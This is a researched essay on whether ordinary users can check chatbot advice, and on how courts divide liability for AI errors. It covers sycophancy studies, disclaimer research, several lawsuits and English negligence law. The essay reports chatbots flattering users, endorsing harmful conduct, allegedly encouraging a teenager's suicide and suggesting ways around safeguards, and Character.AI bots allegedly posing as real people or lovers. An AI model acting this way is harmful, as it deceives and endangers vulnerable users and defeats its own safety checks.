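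People did much better in *But it sounded confident*, a survey by Denecke and Gabarron (2026). The 115 participants, mostly from Germany, Switzerland and the UK, read 15 short exchanges with a chatbot, five of which contained inaccurate advice. Depending on the exchange, between 11% and 36% of participants thought the inaccurate advice was accurate. Across all five, participants accepted the inaccurate advice 23% of the time, rejected it 58% of the time and were otherwise neutral. They also rejected 14% of the accurate advice.

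The type of error probably explains much of the difference. GPT-3 made its mistakes without being asked to, whereas Denecke and Gabarron told an AI tool to write wrong answers, which may have made them easier to spot. No clinician checked which answers were right. Even so, participants did worst on two problems that can be serious, accepting the inaccurate advice 36% of the time for headaches with disturbed vision and 27% of the time for chest pain. They accepted it 11% of the time for heartburn, which many people already know something about.

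There is less evidence on legal advice. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. They could tell the two apart better than chance, but far from perfectly. The researchers did not control for length or complexity, so participants may have preferred the model's style. The experiment also did not test whether participants could recognise correct law, which is a different skill from recognising a lawyer's writing and the one the tenant with an eviction notice needs.

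People are also poor judges of advice about themselves, because they like to hear that they are right. Models tend to flatter their users (sycophancy). Stanford University (2026) reports that in tests on personal dilemmas, models endorsed the user's position 49% more often than humans did. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that, compared with unflattering chatbots, flattering ones left people surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less inclined to repair the relationship. People also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the chatbot more. A user who checks whether an answer seems fair and sensible may therefore accept a flattering answer that misleads her.

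### How often people act on it

Most people seem to follow a chatbot's personal advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had asked for personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The control group's rate suggests that some people simply try whatever comes up in a pleasant conversation. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice. People were about as likely to follow advice when the stakes were high as when they were low.

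The researchers had told everyone that the advice came from an AI and to treat it with caution. But following it was usually reasonable, because only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter replaced those before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 participants (just under 1%) would have received at least one. At that rate, a million such conversations would expose about 9,600 people to potentially harmful messages. The study does not show how many of them would have noticed.

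People reject some bad advice. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants trusted human advisers more than language models, yet were equally persuaded by both in everyday moral dilemmas. However, according to *Tailored to you* (2026), people seldom adopted the AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. Anyone can weigh a moral argument at least roughly, but advice that gives the wrong drug dose or filing deadline may contain no visible flaw in its reasoning.

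### Children and teenagers

These results come almost entirely from adults. Bean's participants were all over 18, and Denecke and Gabarron recruited people aged 18 to 65. Applying the percentages to a thirteen-year-old would be a mistake, even though OpenAI's terms give her the same duty to evaluate answers.

A child has had less time to learn what a normal headache is like or which adults give reliable advice. She may also be unable to act on a sensible answer. If the chatbot tells her to see a doctor, she will often need a parent to arrange it, and she may be trying to hide the problem from that parent. Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT for Teens a poor rating as a product, but this does not show how often teenagers notice when a chatbot fails to direct them to help.

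Some legislators propose warning labels to protect minors. The results of the labelling experiment described below give little reason for optimism about this approach, although the participants were adults and children might respond differently.

### Delusions and suicidal thoughts

Lack of knowledge is a smaller part of the problem for someone with a delusion. She may be well educated and able to look things up, but her illness makes it hard to question the belief she most needs to check. If she distrusts her family and her doctor, she has also lost the people most likely to correct the chatbot. A flattering chatbot is particularly risky for her. According to Stanford University, models endorsed the user's behaviour 47% of the time even when the prompt described something harmful. However, participants in the sycophancy experiments discussed ordinary conflicts, so the results don't show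 how large the effect would be on someone with psychosis.

For a person with suicidal thoughts, the main danger may be an answer that doesn't direct them to help. In the ChatGPT Health test, crisis-support messages appeared unpredictably. They appeared more often when the patient described no specific method of suicide than when the patient did, although clinicians generally treat a specific plan as a sign of greater danger. Someone having suicidal thoughts cannot be expected to notice this failure and make up for it.

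Families have made much stronger claims in lawsuits, including that chatbots encouraged suicide or fed delusions. A lawsuit can reveal what happened in one conversation but not how common such conversations are, and the claims remain allegations until a court rules on them. For ethical reasons, Luettgau and colleagues avoided such cases. They studied single structured conversations with members of the general public, not the long or crisis-driven use that has caused most concern. Their reassuring safety figures therefore provide little evidence about people in crisis.

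### Low literacy

People who read with difficulty may not understand an AI answer well enough to judge it. Anil, Maramba and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 24 studies of chatbot answers about long-term illness. The answers were often complex and came with unreliable citations. Most of the studies used small panels of experts to rate the answers, so they provide better evidence about the text than about its readers.

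Denecke and Gabarron found no link between how well people thought they understood health information and how far they trusted the chatbot. But only six of their 115 participants rated their own understanding as low, far too few to establish whether such people trust it more or less than others do. Self-ratings are also a weak measure, since people with poor understanding may not know it.

Chatbots could help this group understand advice. Shekar's participants found the AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers, and a user can always ask for simpler words. But simpler wording does not make an answer easier to check, and the inaccurate answers in that study were as easy to understand as the accurate ones. Someone who struggles to write may also leave out more of her symptoms, which was the first mistake Bean's participants made.

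### People who represent themselves in court

Courts see the results when people without lawyers rely on AI. Hicks notes that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves.

Lay people may just use AI more, so this does not show that they are more careless. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits they examined, which were filed in two California counties in 2026 and excluded debt collection. Hicks points out that people often turn to these tools because they cannot get a lawyer.

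People without lawyers are held to much the same formal standard as lawyers. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, any "attorney or unrepresented party" who signs a filing vouches that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their legal arguments have a proper basis. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, and the drafting committee noted in 1983 that judges can allow for the position of people without lawyers. In *Barton v Wright Hassall* (2018), the UK Supreme Court similarly held that having no lawyer may affect how a judge manages a case, but does not usually justify a lower standard of compliance with the rules.

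Both positions predate chatbots, and under both, individual judges decide how severely to treat an invented citation from someone with no legal training. There is a fair case for expecting some checking, since invented citations are easy to look up. Hicks describes free tools that anyone can use to check AI's work against real American court records.

It is much less fair to expect her to find out whether a real case supports her argument. If a chatbot misstated the Housing Act, as the barrister did in *Ayinde*, a tenant would have to find the right section and notice the difference. If she misses the error, she may lose her home even if the judge is lenient about sanctions.

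### Whether disclaimers help

Companies often rely on warnings to prompt users to check. Estimates of how common these warnings are depend heavily on what researchers count. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and looked for explicit statements that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from the only 2022 model they tested and in 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. On mental health questions, the 2022 model included such a statement in 80.7% of its answers, while three of the four 2025 models never did.

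But Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which models give routinely. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) put 227 real patients' questions to four models from 2024 and 2025. In 97% of the answers, the model advised the patient to consult a professional, at least if things got worse. Models have largely stopped telling patients that they are AI, but they now usually refer them to a professional. That is probably an improvement, since "see a doctor today" is more useful to a patient than "I am an AI".

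The frequency of disclaimers varies widely in other recent tests. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found them in 82.8% of written answers about back pain but in 28% of answers that involved images. ChatGPT 5 included one in every written answer but in none of its answers about images. The placement of disclaimers also matters, and Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, criticises how Google presents its warnings about the AI summaries that appear above its search results.

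A referral that appears in nearly every answer is also less useful as a warning. In the study by Reis and colleagues, about a third of the questions described symptoms for which online advice was enough to begin with, yet three of the four models gave a clear or urgent referral in nearly nine out of ten answers. These models used stronger wording for more urgent cases, but a user who has learned to skip the last line of every answer may still miss it.

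The best test of whether warnings change behaviour comes from Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 adults discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation:

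- a reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a human
- a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong
- the same warning, plus a statement that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The simple reminder had no detectable effect on any measure. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective, but did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to apologise. A company that measured only trust would have concluded that its warnings worked. The stronger warnings may still have had a small benefit, because the estimates leaned towards people being slightly less sure of themselves.

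Flattery may be harder to resist than a factual mistake, so evidence about flattery does not prove that the warning "AI can make mistakes" is useless on a medical answer. Ibrahim and colleagues raise that as an open question. Denecke and Gabarron found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, but they did not assign the disclaimers at random. Participants in Luettgau's study mostly followed the advice despite being told to be cautious.

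A general warning doesn't show users which answers are wrong. The traffic-light ratings that helped doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, by contrast, were specific to each case. A sentence in a company's terms of use, which most people never open, helps users even less than the banners did, whatever protection it gives the company in court.

### When there is no professional to ask

The strongest reason to let people use chatbots anyway is that many have no better source. Reis and colleagues cite a survey in which people without regular access to primary care were particularly likely to ask AI for medical advice. For them, an answer that is right most of the time may be much better than guessing.

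Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports a Pew Research Center survey in which nearly all Americans who used chatbots for health found the information helpful. Their reasons for using them included diagnosing themselves and understanding test results. The survey is weak evidence that the answers were correct, because people can find wrong information helpful, as Shekar's participants did. It is better evidence that the answers met a need, especially for someone who already has a doctor's test results and wants to know what the words mean.

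Cheng (2026), writing for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study of an AI symptom-assessment platform in which Cotte and colleagues followed both what patients intended to do and the care they actually sought. After using the platform, patients were less uncertain and made more appropriate use of health services. This is compatible with Bean's result, because a tool designed for this one job can prompt users for the relevant details, whereas Bean's participants had to work out for themselves what to tell a general chatbot.

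In Bean's experiment, participants with a chatbot chose the right response about as often as those without one, so the experiment does not show that chatbots made people's decisions worse. But the control group had the internet and a good public health website, and did better at naming the condition. The realistic alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine, so a chatbot may benefit someone without a doctor less than a comparison with no advice would suggest.

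Some uses avoid the problem by leaving the checking to a professional. The tool in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) talks to patients before an appointment and writes a sheet with their questions for the doctor and relevant medical history. If the sheet contains an error, the doctor can correct it at the appointment. People who use a chatbot because they cannot get an appointment don't have that protection.

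## What courts have made of the argument that the user should have checked

Companies sued over a wrong or harmful AI output often reply that the user should have checked it. Experiments suggest that many users would have struggled to do so, but courts decide cases on what a particular person read and knew, and on what the claimant has to prove. The argument failed for an airline and for Google, while a version of it helped OpenAI defeat a radio host's claim. In the best-known case about a user's suicide, the parties settled before trial.

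These outcomes carry different weight. A complaint contains untested allegations. If the defendant asks for early dismissal, an American judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. At summary judgment, the judge looks at the evidence and can end the case in one side's favor if no reasonable jury could find for the other. A settlement ends a case without deciding who was right.

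### An airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt paid a little over C$1,600 for flights to Toronto and back, then applied for the discount. Air Canada refused because its policy did not cover completed trips.

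The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there. Few AI outputs are so easy to check, but Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, still rejected the argument. He said Air Canada had not explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should "double-check information found in one part of its website" against another part.

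To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The argument that Moffatt should have checked matters most to reasonable reliance. If a reasonable customer would have checked, the claim can fail completely, whereas contributory negligence only reduces the damages.

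Clicking the link would have left Moffatt with two contradictory statements from the same company and no way to tell which one it would honour. Moffatt did phone the airline that day to ask how large the discount was, and there was no evidence that the employee mentioned applying after travel.

Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

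The decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used generative AI. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not supply the relevant text, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. He did not have to decide whether a clearly worded term would have protected the airline.

Even so, his reasoning seems right when a company tells customers about its own policies. Air Canada sets its policy and can correct its chatbot for all customers at once. It told Moffatt in February 2023 that it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. OpenAI is in a different position when a tenant asks ChatGPT about eviction law, because it did not write the law and never promised to apply it.

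### A journalist who doubted ChatGPT

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the user did check, which helped OpenAI. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, it invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement, according to *AI one year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us* (Tedone, 2026). ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the document he had linked, and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. Riehl had the real document and worked out within about 90 minutes that the allegation was false, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*.

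Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In January 2024 the Superior Court of Gwinnett County allowed the case to continue, without giving reasons, in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*. In May 2025, after considering the evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three separate grounds.

One ground for the ruling was that the output did not defame Walters. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if readers could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up and had seen repeated warnings about it. Judge Cason wrote that a reasonable reader in his position would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it", in a passage quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*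 on Eric Goldman's blog.

That comes close to saying that users should check, but Cason was deciding how Riehl would have understood the words, not whether he had been careless. Walters was not the user and had no opportunity to check the conversation. Any carelessness by Riehl would not have been Walters's fault.

Cason also ruled against Walters because he had not proved fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done to avoid such errors, and did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts as industry-leading. As a public figure, he also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would invent things. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful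 the company was, which is strict liability, not negligence.

Her answer leaves room for a better-prepared claimant to identify a specific precaution that OpenAI should have taken. But Goldman, a law professor, points out that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard courts would measure it against.

Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss. Any of the three grounds would have defeated his claim, so the case is weak evidence that warnings alone protect a developer. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports, however, that the judge considered the lack of defamatory meaning sufficient by itself. Goldman comments that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, suits over chatbot defamation have little chance of success.

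AEI (2025), a conservative American think tank, welcomes the result in Walters's case because it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors. Walters would have had a better chance of winning against the newspaper if the journalist had printed the allegation. That division of responsibility is reasonable when the user is a professional whose job includes checking allegations before publishing them. It works less well if a chatbot repeats a falsehood in private conversations with thousands of people, most of whom are not journalists. The person it concerns may lose customers without ever learning why. Tedone expects that as people trust AI more, it will become harder to assume that reasonable users doubt what it tells them.

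Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, written while the case was under way, reports that OpenAI also argued that its terms of use make users "responsible" for outputs. OpenAI used this argument to support its claim that it had not published the statement. It won on three grounds, none of which depended on this argument.

### Google's AI Overviews

In January 2026, people who typed a Munich publisher's name into Google saw a suggestion to add the German word for "scam". If they accepted it, an AI-written summary above the search results said that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The summary listed supposed tricks, such as luring customers into subscriptions, and advised readers how to respond. Google's AI had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

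The publisher and a related company complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not deal with complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. Three weeks later, it asked for more information. On 28 May the Munich Regional Court, LG München I (2026), granted an interim injunction banning most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

At the hearing, Google argued that users could follow the links to see whether the summary matched its sources, and knew that they should not trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true but held that Google was still liable. They relied on German press law, under which a newspaper can be liable for a front-page statement that makes sense on its own, even if readers could learn more from the article inside. Google's summary also made sense on its own. It contained no hint that it might be unreliable,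 so readers had no particular reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to distrust it and open every link.

Following the links is often a poor way to check an AI summary. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that Google's summaries were correct 91% of the time but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers. Out of 100 answers, about 40 would be correct and supported, 51 correct but unsupported, and 9 wrong. A reader who rejected every unsupported answer would therefore reject about 51 correct answers to avoid at most 9 wrong ones.

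Under German law, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages has to act only when somebody alerts it to an obvious violation, because search engines could not work if they had to check everything in advance. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the Munich judges treated Google as directly liable instead, because its AI wrote statements that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could compare those statements with the sources without contacting anyone. The publishers could not sue the websites, which had never made the claims.

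The judges did not need to decide whether Google's duty to examine a summary might begin only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained and Google had still not compared the summary with its sources. They refused to ban the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions in a dubious way, because the summaries did not contain it and Google was not responsible if a reader inferred it. By the time of the decision, newer summaries were warning readers not to confuse the publisher with one of the dubious companies. The judges granted the injunction anyway, because nothing guaranteed that the old claims would not return.

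The ruling is provisional and did not award damages. Google said in June that it would appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). Google has also repeated its argument that people can "dig deeper and verify". There appears to have been no decision on the appeal by early December 2026.

On 1 June, LG Berlin II (2026) sided with Google on a related question, rejecting a perfume company's application for an interim order over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents. According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, the Berlin court saw AI summaries as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited liability. The case concerned trade marks and unfair competition, not false accusations, so it does not fully conflict with the Munich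 decision. Vetrugno finds more support for the Munich approach in decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may now settle the question nationwide.

### Why OpenAI won and Google lost

The cases involved different facts and legal claims, so American and European attitudes to technology may not fully explain the difference.

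| | *Walters* | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Who read the output | One journalist who knew that ChatGPT invents things | Potentially anyone who searched for the publisher |
| Warnings | Repeated, including two about this particular request | No warning of unreliability in the summary |
| What the claimant wanted | Money | An order to stop the claims |
| Did the claimant have to prove fault? | Yes | No |
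| Harm | None, as Walters admitted | A serious threat to the publishers' business reputation |

The courts also differed on whose understanding mattered. Cason asked how a reasonable person with Riehl's knowledge would have understood the output, while the Munich judges asked how a sensible average user would see the summary. Under the Munich approach, one journalist's scepticism would not have helped Google much, because other people could see the summary too.

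Fault probably mattered even more. Walters's claim would have failed in Georgia even if Riehl had believed the output, because Walters could not show that OpenAI had been careless or that he had suffered any loss. The Munich publishers did not need to show carelessness or a specific financial loss to get an injunction. If they sue Google for damages, German law will normally require them to prove fault.

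An English court might reach the same result as the Georgia court without relying on warnings. Tedone notes that a claimant in England and Wales must show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if the only reader did not believe the statement.

The warnings in *Walters* were unusually good. ChatGPT displayed warnings that it could not open the document and that the lawsuit was too recent for it to have information about, so Riehl knew why he should doubt the answer. A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't tell users why they should doubt a particular answer. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, even strong warnings lowered people's trust in a flattering chatbot without reliably reducing its influence on them. If courts treat any visible warning as proof that users were sceptical, developers could gain legal protection from notices that leave users as easily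 misled as before.

Google might respond to the Munich ruling by adding such a notice. That would remove one of the judges' reasons, but not their view that the summary was Google's own statement. The notice would also make it harder for Google to argue that the feature saves people time.

### What terms of use can do

A warning can affect what a user believes, and so whether it was reasonable to rely on an answer. A contract term can instead make the user agree in advance to bear the loss. OpenAI tries to do both in its consumer terms, with an instruction to evaluate outputs and a "sole risk" clause.

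A contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. Walters sued over a conversation between OpenAI and somebody else, and the publishers complained about what Google had told other people. A patient whose doctor relies on a chatbot has not accepted the chatbot's terms for that conversation either. The "sole risk" clause therefore helps a developer most when the user is the person harmed, as is usually the case for members of the public.

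Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot use its terms or a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. A consumer also does not voluntarily accept a risk merely by agreeing to such a term or knowing about it. This largely defeats a "sole risk" clause if a chatbot's medical advice injures a British user, though she would still have to prove negligence.

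In California, where OpenAI is based, courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that excuse gross negligence, and a seller usually cannot use a contract to avoid strict liability for injuries from a defective product. State law also lets minors cancel most contracts, and lets their heirs do so if the minor dies. OpenAI's terms may therefore protect it much less than their wording implies if the user who clicked "agree" was thirteen.

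Terms are more effective against claims for purely financial losses. A tenant who loses £5,000 because of bad advice about a deadline would have to overcome both the instruction to evaluate the answer and the cap on damages, and consumer law would help her only if a court found the terms unfair.

Claimants may try to avoid this problem by suing over the company's advertising. *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (Daily Journal, July 2026) reported a federal lawsuit by a Californian business owner who says OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's ability to give reliable business and legal advice. These are allegations, but the approach is promising. If a company encourages people to use a product for advice, a term telling them not to rely on that advice looks less like a fair warning. The owner would still have to show which of OpenAI's statements were misleading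 and that relying on them was reasonable despite the terms.

### Garcia: product or service?

The argument is harder to make in lawsuits over suicides, because the harm usually does not come from a fact that the user could have looked up. Megan Garcia, whose son's suicide led to the free-speech dispute with Character.AI described earlier, also sued the company's founders and Google. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged that the designers made the app manipulative, with chatbots that misrepresented themselves as real people and even as lovers. In her testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also objected to features such as a memory that builds a psychiatric profile of a child. Looking up answers elsewhere would not have protected her son from any of this.

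The parties disagreed about whether the app was a product. If it was, Garcia could use strict product liability, but if it was a service, she would probably have to prove negligence.

American courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court for the western United States refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because the claim concerned the ideas in the book, not the physical object. It contrasted the encyclopedia with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot's medical advice resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts in some ways.

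In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled in Garcia's case that the app is a product for these claims "so far as" they arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to the passage that Law360 quotes. She did not extend this to everything the app's chatbots wrote. The passage therefore supports a narrower reading than those of commentators, some of whom say that she held a chatbot to be a product and others that she left the question open. Whether the app was actually defective remained a question for trial.

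Garcia's lawyers read the ruling more broadly. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) says that the judge reached the core issue of whether the language model behind the chatbots is a defective product. The judge let Garcia pursue that claim but did not decide it in Garcia's favour.

Conway's distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is a feature of the app, but harder to apply to a chatbot that encourages a teenager's despair. In that case the harm comes through words, but the company trained the model that produced them. Conway thought the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". On that reasoning, a tenant would have to prove more than that a chatbot gave her the wrong deadline. She might argue that it was defective because it did not prompt her for the country she lived in.

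The decision was a ruling on the pleadings, so it did not establish that any of Garcia's allegations were true. Conway allowed the product claims to proceed and, according to Futurism, dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. A report republished by the Free Speech Center at MTSU says she also kept Google in the case over its alleged role in helping to develop the technology. Eric Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on his blog, that early victories like this may give claimants false hope.

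Garcia's case settled in January 2026, before a jury could decide causation. She would have had to show that a defect in the app contributed to her son's death. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions such as when the defendant had a special duty to protect the person. Chat records can show what a chatbot wrote, but not what the person would have done without it. Causation was much simpler in Moffatt's case, because the tribunal only had to decide whether someone who asked about a discount would have bought expensive tickets without one.

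### Raine: misuse instead of checking

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI rushed the model to market.

In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said he had been having suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also blamed his "misuse" of the product. Its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also cited its terms against treating outputs as the only source of truth.

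OpenAI mainly argues that Adam used ChatGPT in a forbidden way, not that he failed to verify what it told him. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. The family alleges that the chatbot suggested how he could get around its safeguards.

OpenAI's terms may hurt this defence as much as they help it. In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company that bans using its product for self-harm has foreseen that some people will try. The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, because they bear on whether the safeguards were reasonable. But a jury might give the referrals little weight if the chatbot tells a teenager to seek help and then continues the conversation he needed help to stop.

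A court could also reduce the damages if it found Adam partly at fault. California allows this even under strict product liability, and contributory negligence works in much the same way in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's analysis. California courts normally judge a minor's conduct against that of a reasonably careful person of the same age, knowledge and experience, so a 16-year-old in distress would not have to meet the standard of a healthy adult who had read the terms. OpenAI's answer does not show how far the company would press these points before a jury, since defendants often list every defence they might need and drop some later.

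### Suits that could settle the argument

A group of claims against OpenAI is proceeding in San Francisco as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, under a California procedure that lets one judge handle similar lawsuits from different counties. A single ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product, or on how far misuse counts as a defence, could therefore affect many families at once. Grouping the claims doesn't imply that any of the allegations are true.

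A Florida pastor's suit is closer to the mushroom case because it concerns medical advice given to a user. If a court treats such advice as mere information, the pastor will find it hard to establish strict liability and will probably have to prove negligence instead. The company could then argue that he should have asked a doctor.

State governments can avoid much of the argument that users should have checked. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. Tech Policy Press, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, reports their allegation that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and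 wants to work with the states on policy.

A state that sues a company for misleading consumers usually has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive people, not that any particular user was careful. OpenAI can cite its disclaimers as evidence that it was open about ChatGPT's errors. The states can reply that few people read the terms and that OpenAI's public statements gave a different impression. In such a case, what OpenAI led users to expect matters much more than whether an individual user should have checked an answer.

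## Ways the law can divide responsibility

Legislators and judges have come up with several ways to deal with an error that the user could not have caught. Some apply ordinary negligence law, some make the developer pay for defective software, and one proposal would protect developers who publish their tools' weaknesses. Applying each to the same patient's case shows how much the results differ.

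The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) includes an invented case that comes close to the problem of users who cannot evaluate AI outputs. A 64-year-old man with a cough has a chest X-ray. AI software highlights nothing, and a radiologist, reassured by this, reports no significant abnormality. Six months later, doctors find lung cancer that has spread to his bones. The first X-ray had shown an abnormality that should have prompted further tests, so this radiologist could have caught the error.

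Suppose instead that no radiologist could have seen the tumour on the X-ray. A woman has an X-ray at a National Health Service (NHS) hospital, which uses an AI tool to decide who also needs a CT scan. Before the hospital had the tool, her doctor would have ordered a CT scan for anyone with her symptoms, and the scan would have shown the tumour. The tool marks the X-ray as clear, the doctor accepts the result, and she goes home without a CT scan.

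### English law: the hospital may pay first

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement predicts that contracts will settle most disputes between companies. An NHS patient has no contract with the tool's developer, so she would normally have to sue for negligence.

Her claim against the doctor would probably fail if relying on the tool was reasonable. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that courts will still ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, and whether that practice stands up to logical analysis.

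The hospital is a better target for a claim because it owes patients a non-delegable duty. In the taskforce's example, an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a company cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect in the tool was the developer's fault.

The hospital still would not have to pay for every missed tumour. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, trace the duty to *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable if the contractor's staff had been careless. On that reasoning, our patient doesn't have to show that the hospital was careless, but she probably has to show that the developer was. If the developer tested the tool properly and it still missed her tumour, she may get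 no compensation from anyone.

It is also uncertain whether a company that sells software to a hospital is performing the hospital's work, as the swimming contractor performed the school's. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), the House of Lords refused to treat the supplier of a tool in this way. A metal tool had splintered and injured a worker's eye, and the Lords held that his employer, which had bought it from a reputable supplier, was not liable for the manufacturer's carelessness. Parliament reversed this rule in 1969, so an employer is now liable to a worker injured by defective equipment if the defect was somebody else's fault, even if nobody can identify whose. A similar law for patients would remove the doubt about software and spare them from working out which company in the supply chain made the mistake.

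#### Recovering the money from the developer

A hospital that compensates a patient can claim a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The court decides what share is fair, which can be the whole amount. But the hospital can only claim from someone who is also liable to the patient for the same harm, so it has to show that the developer owed the patient a duty and breached it.

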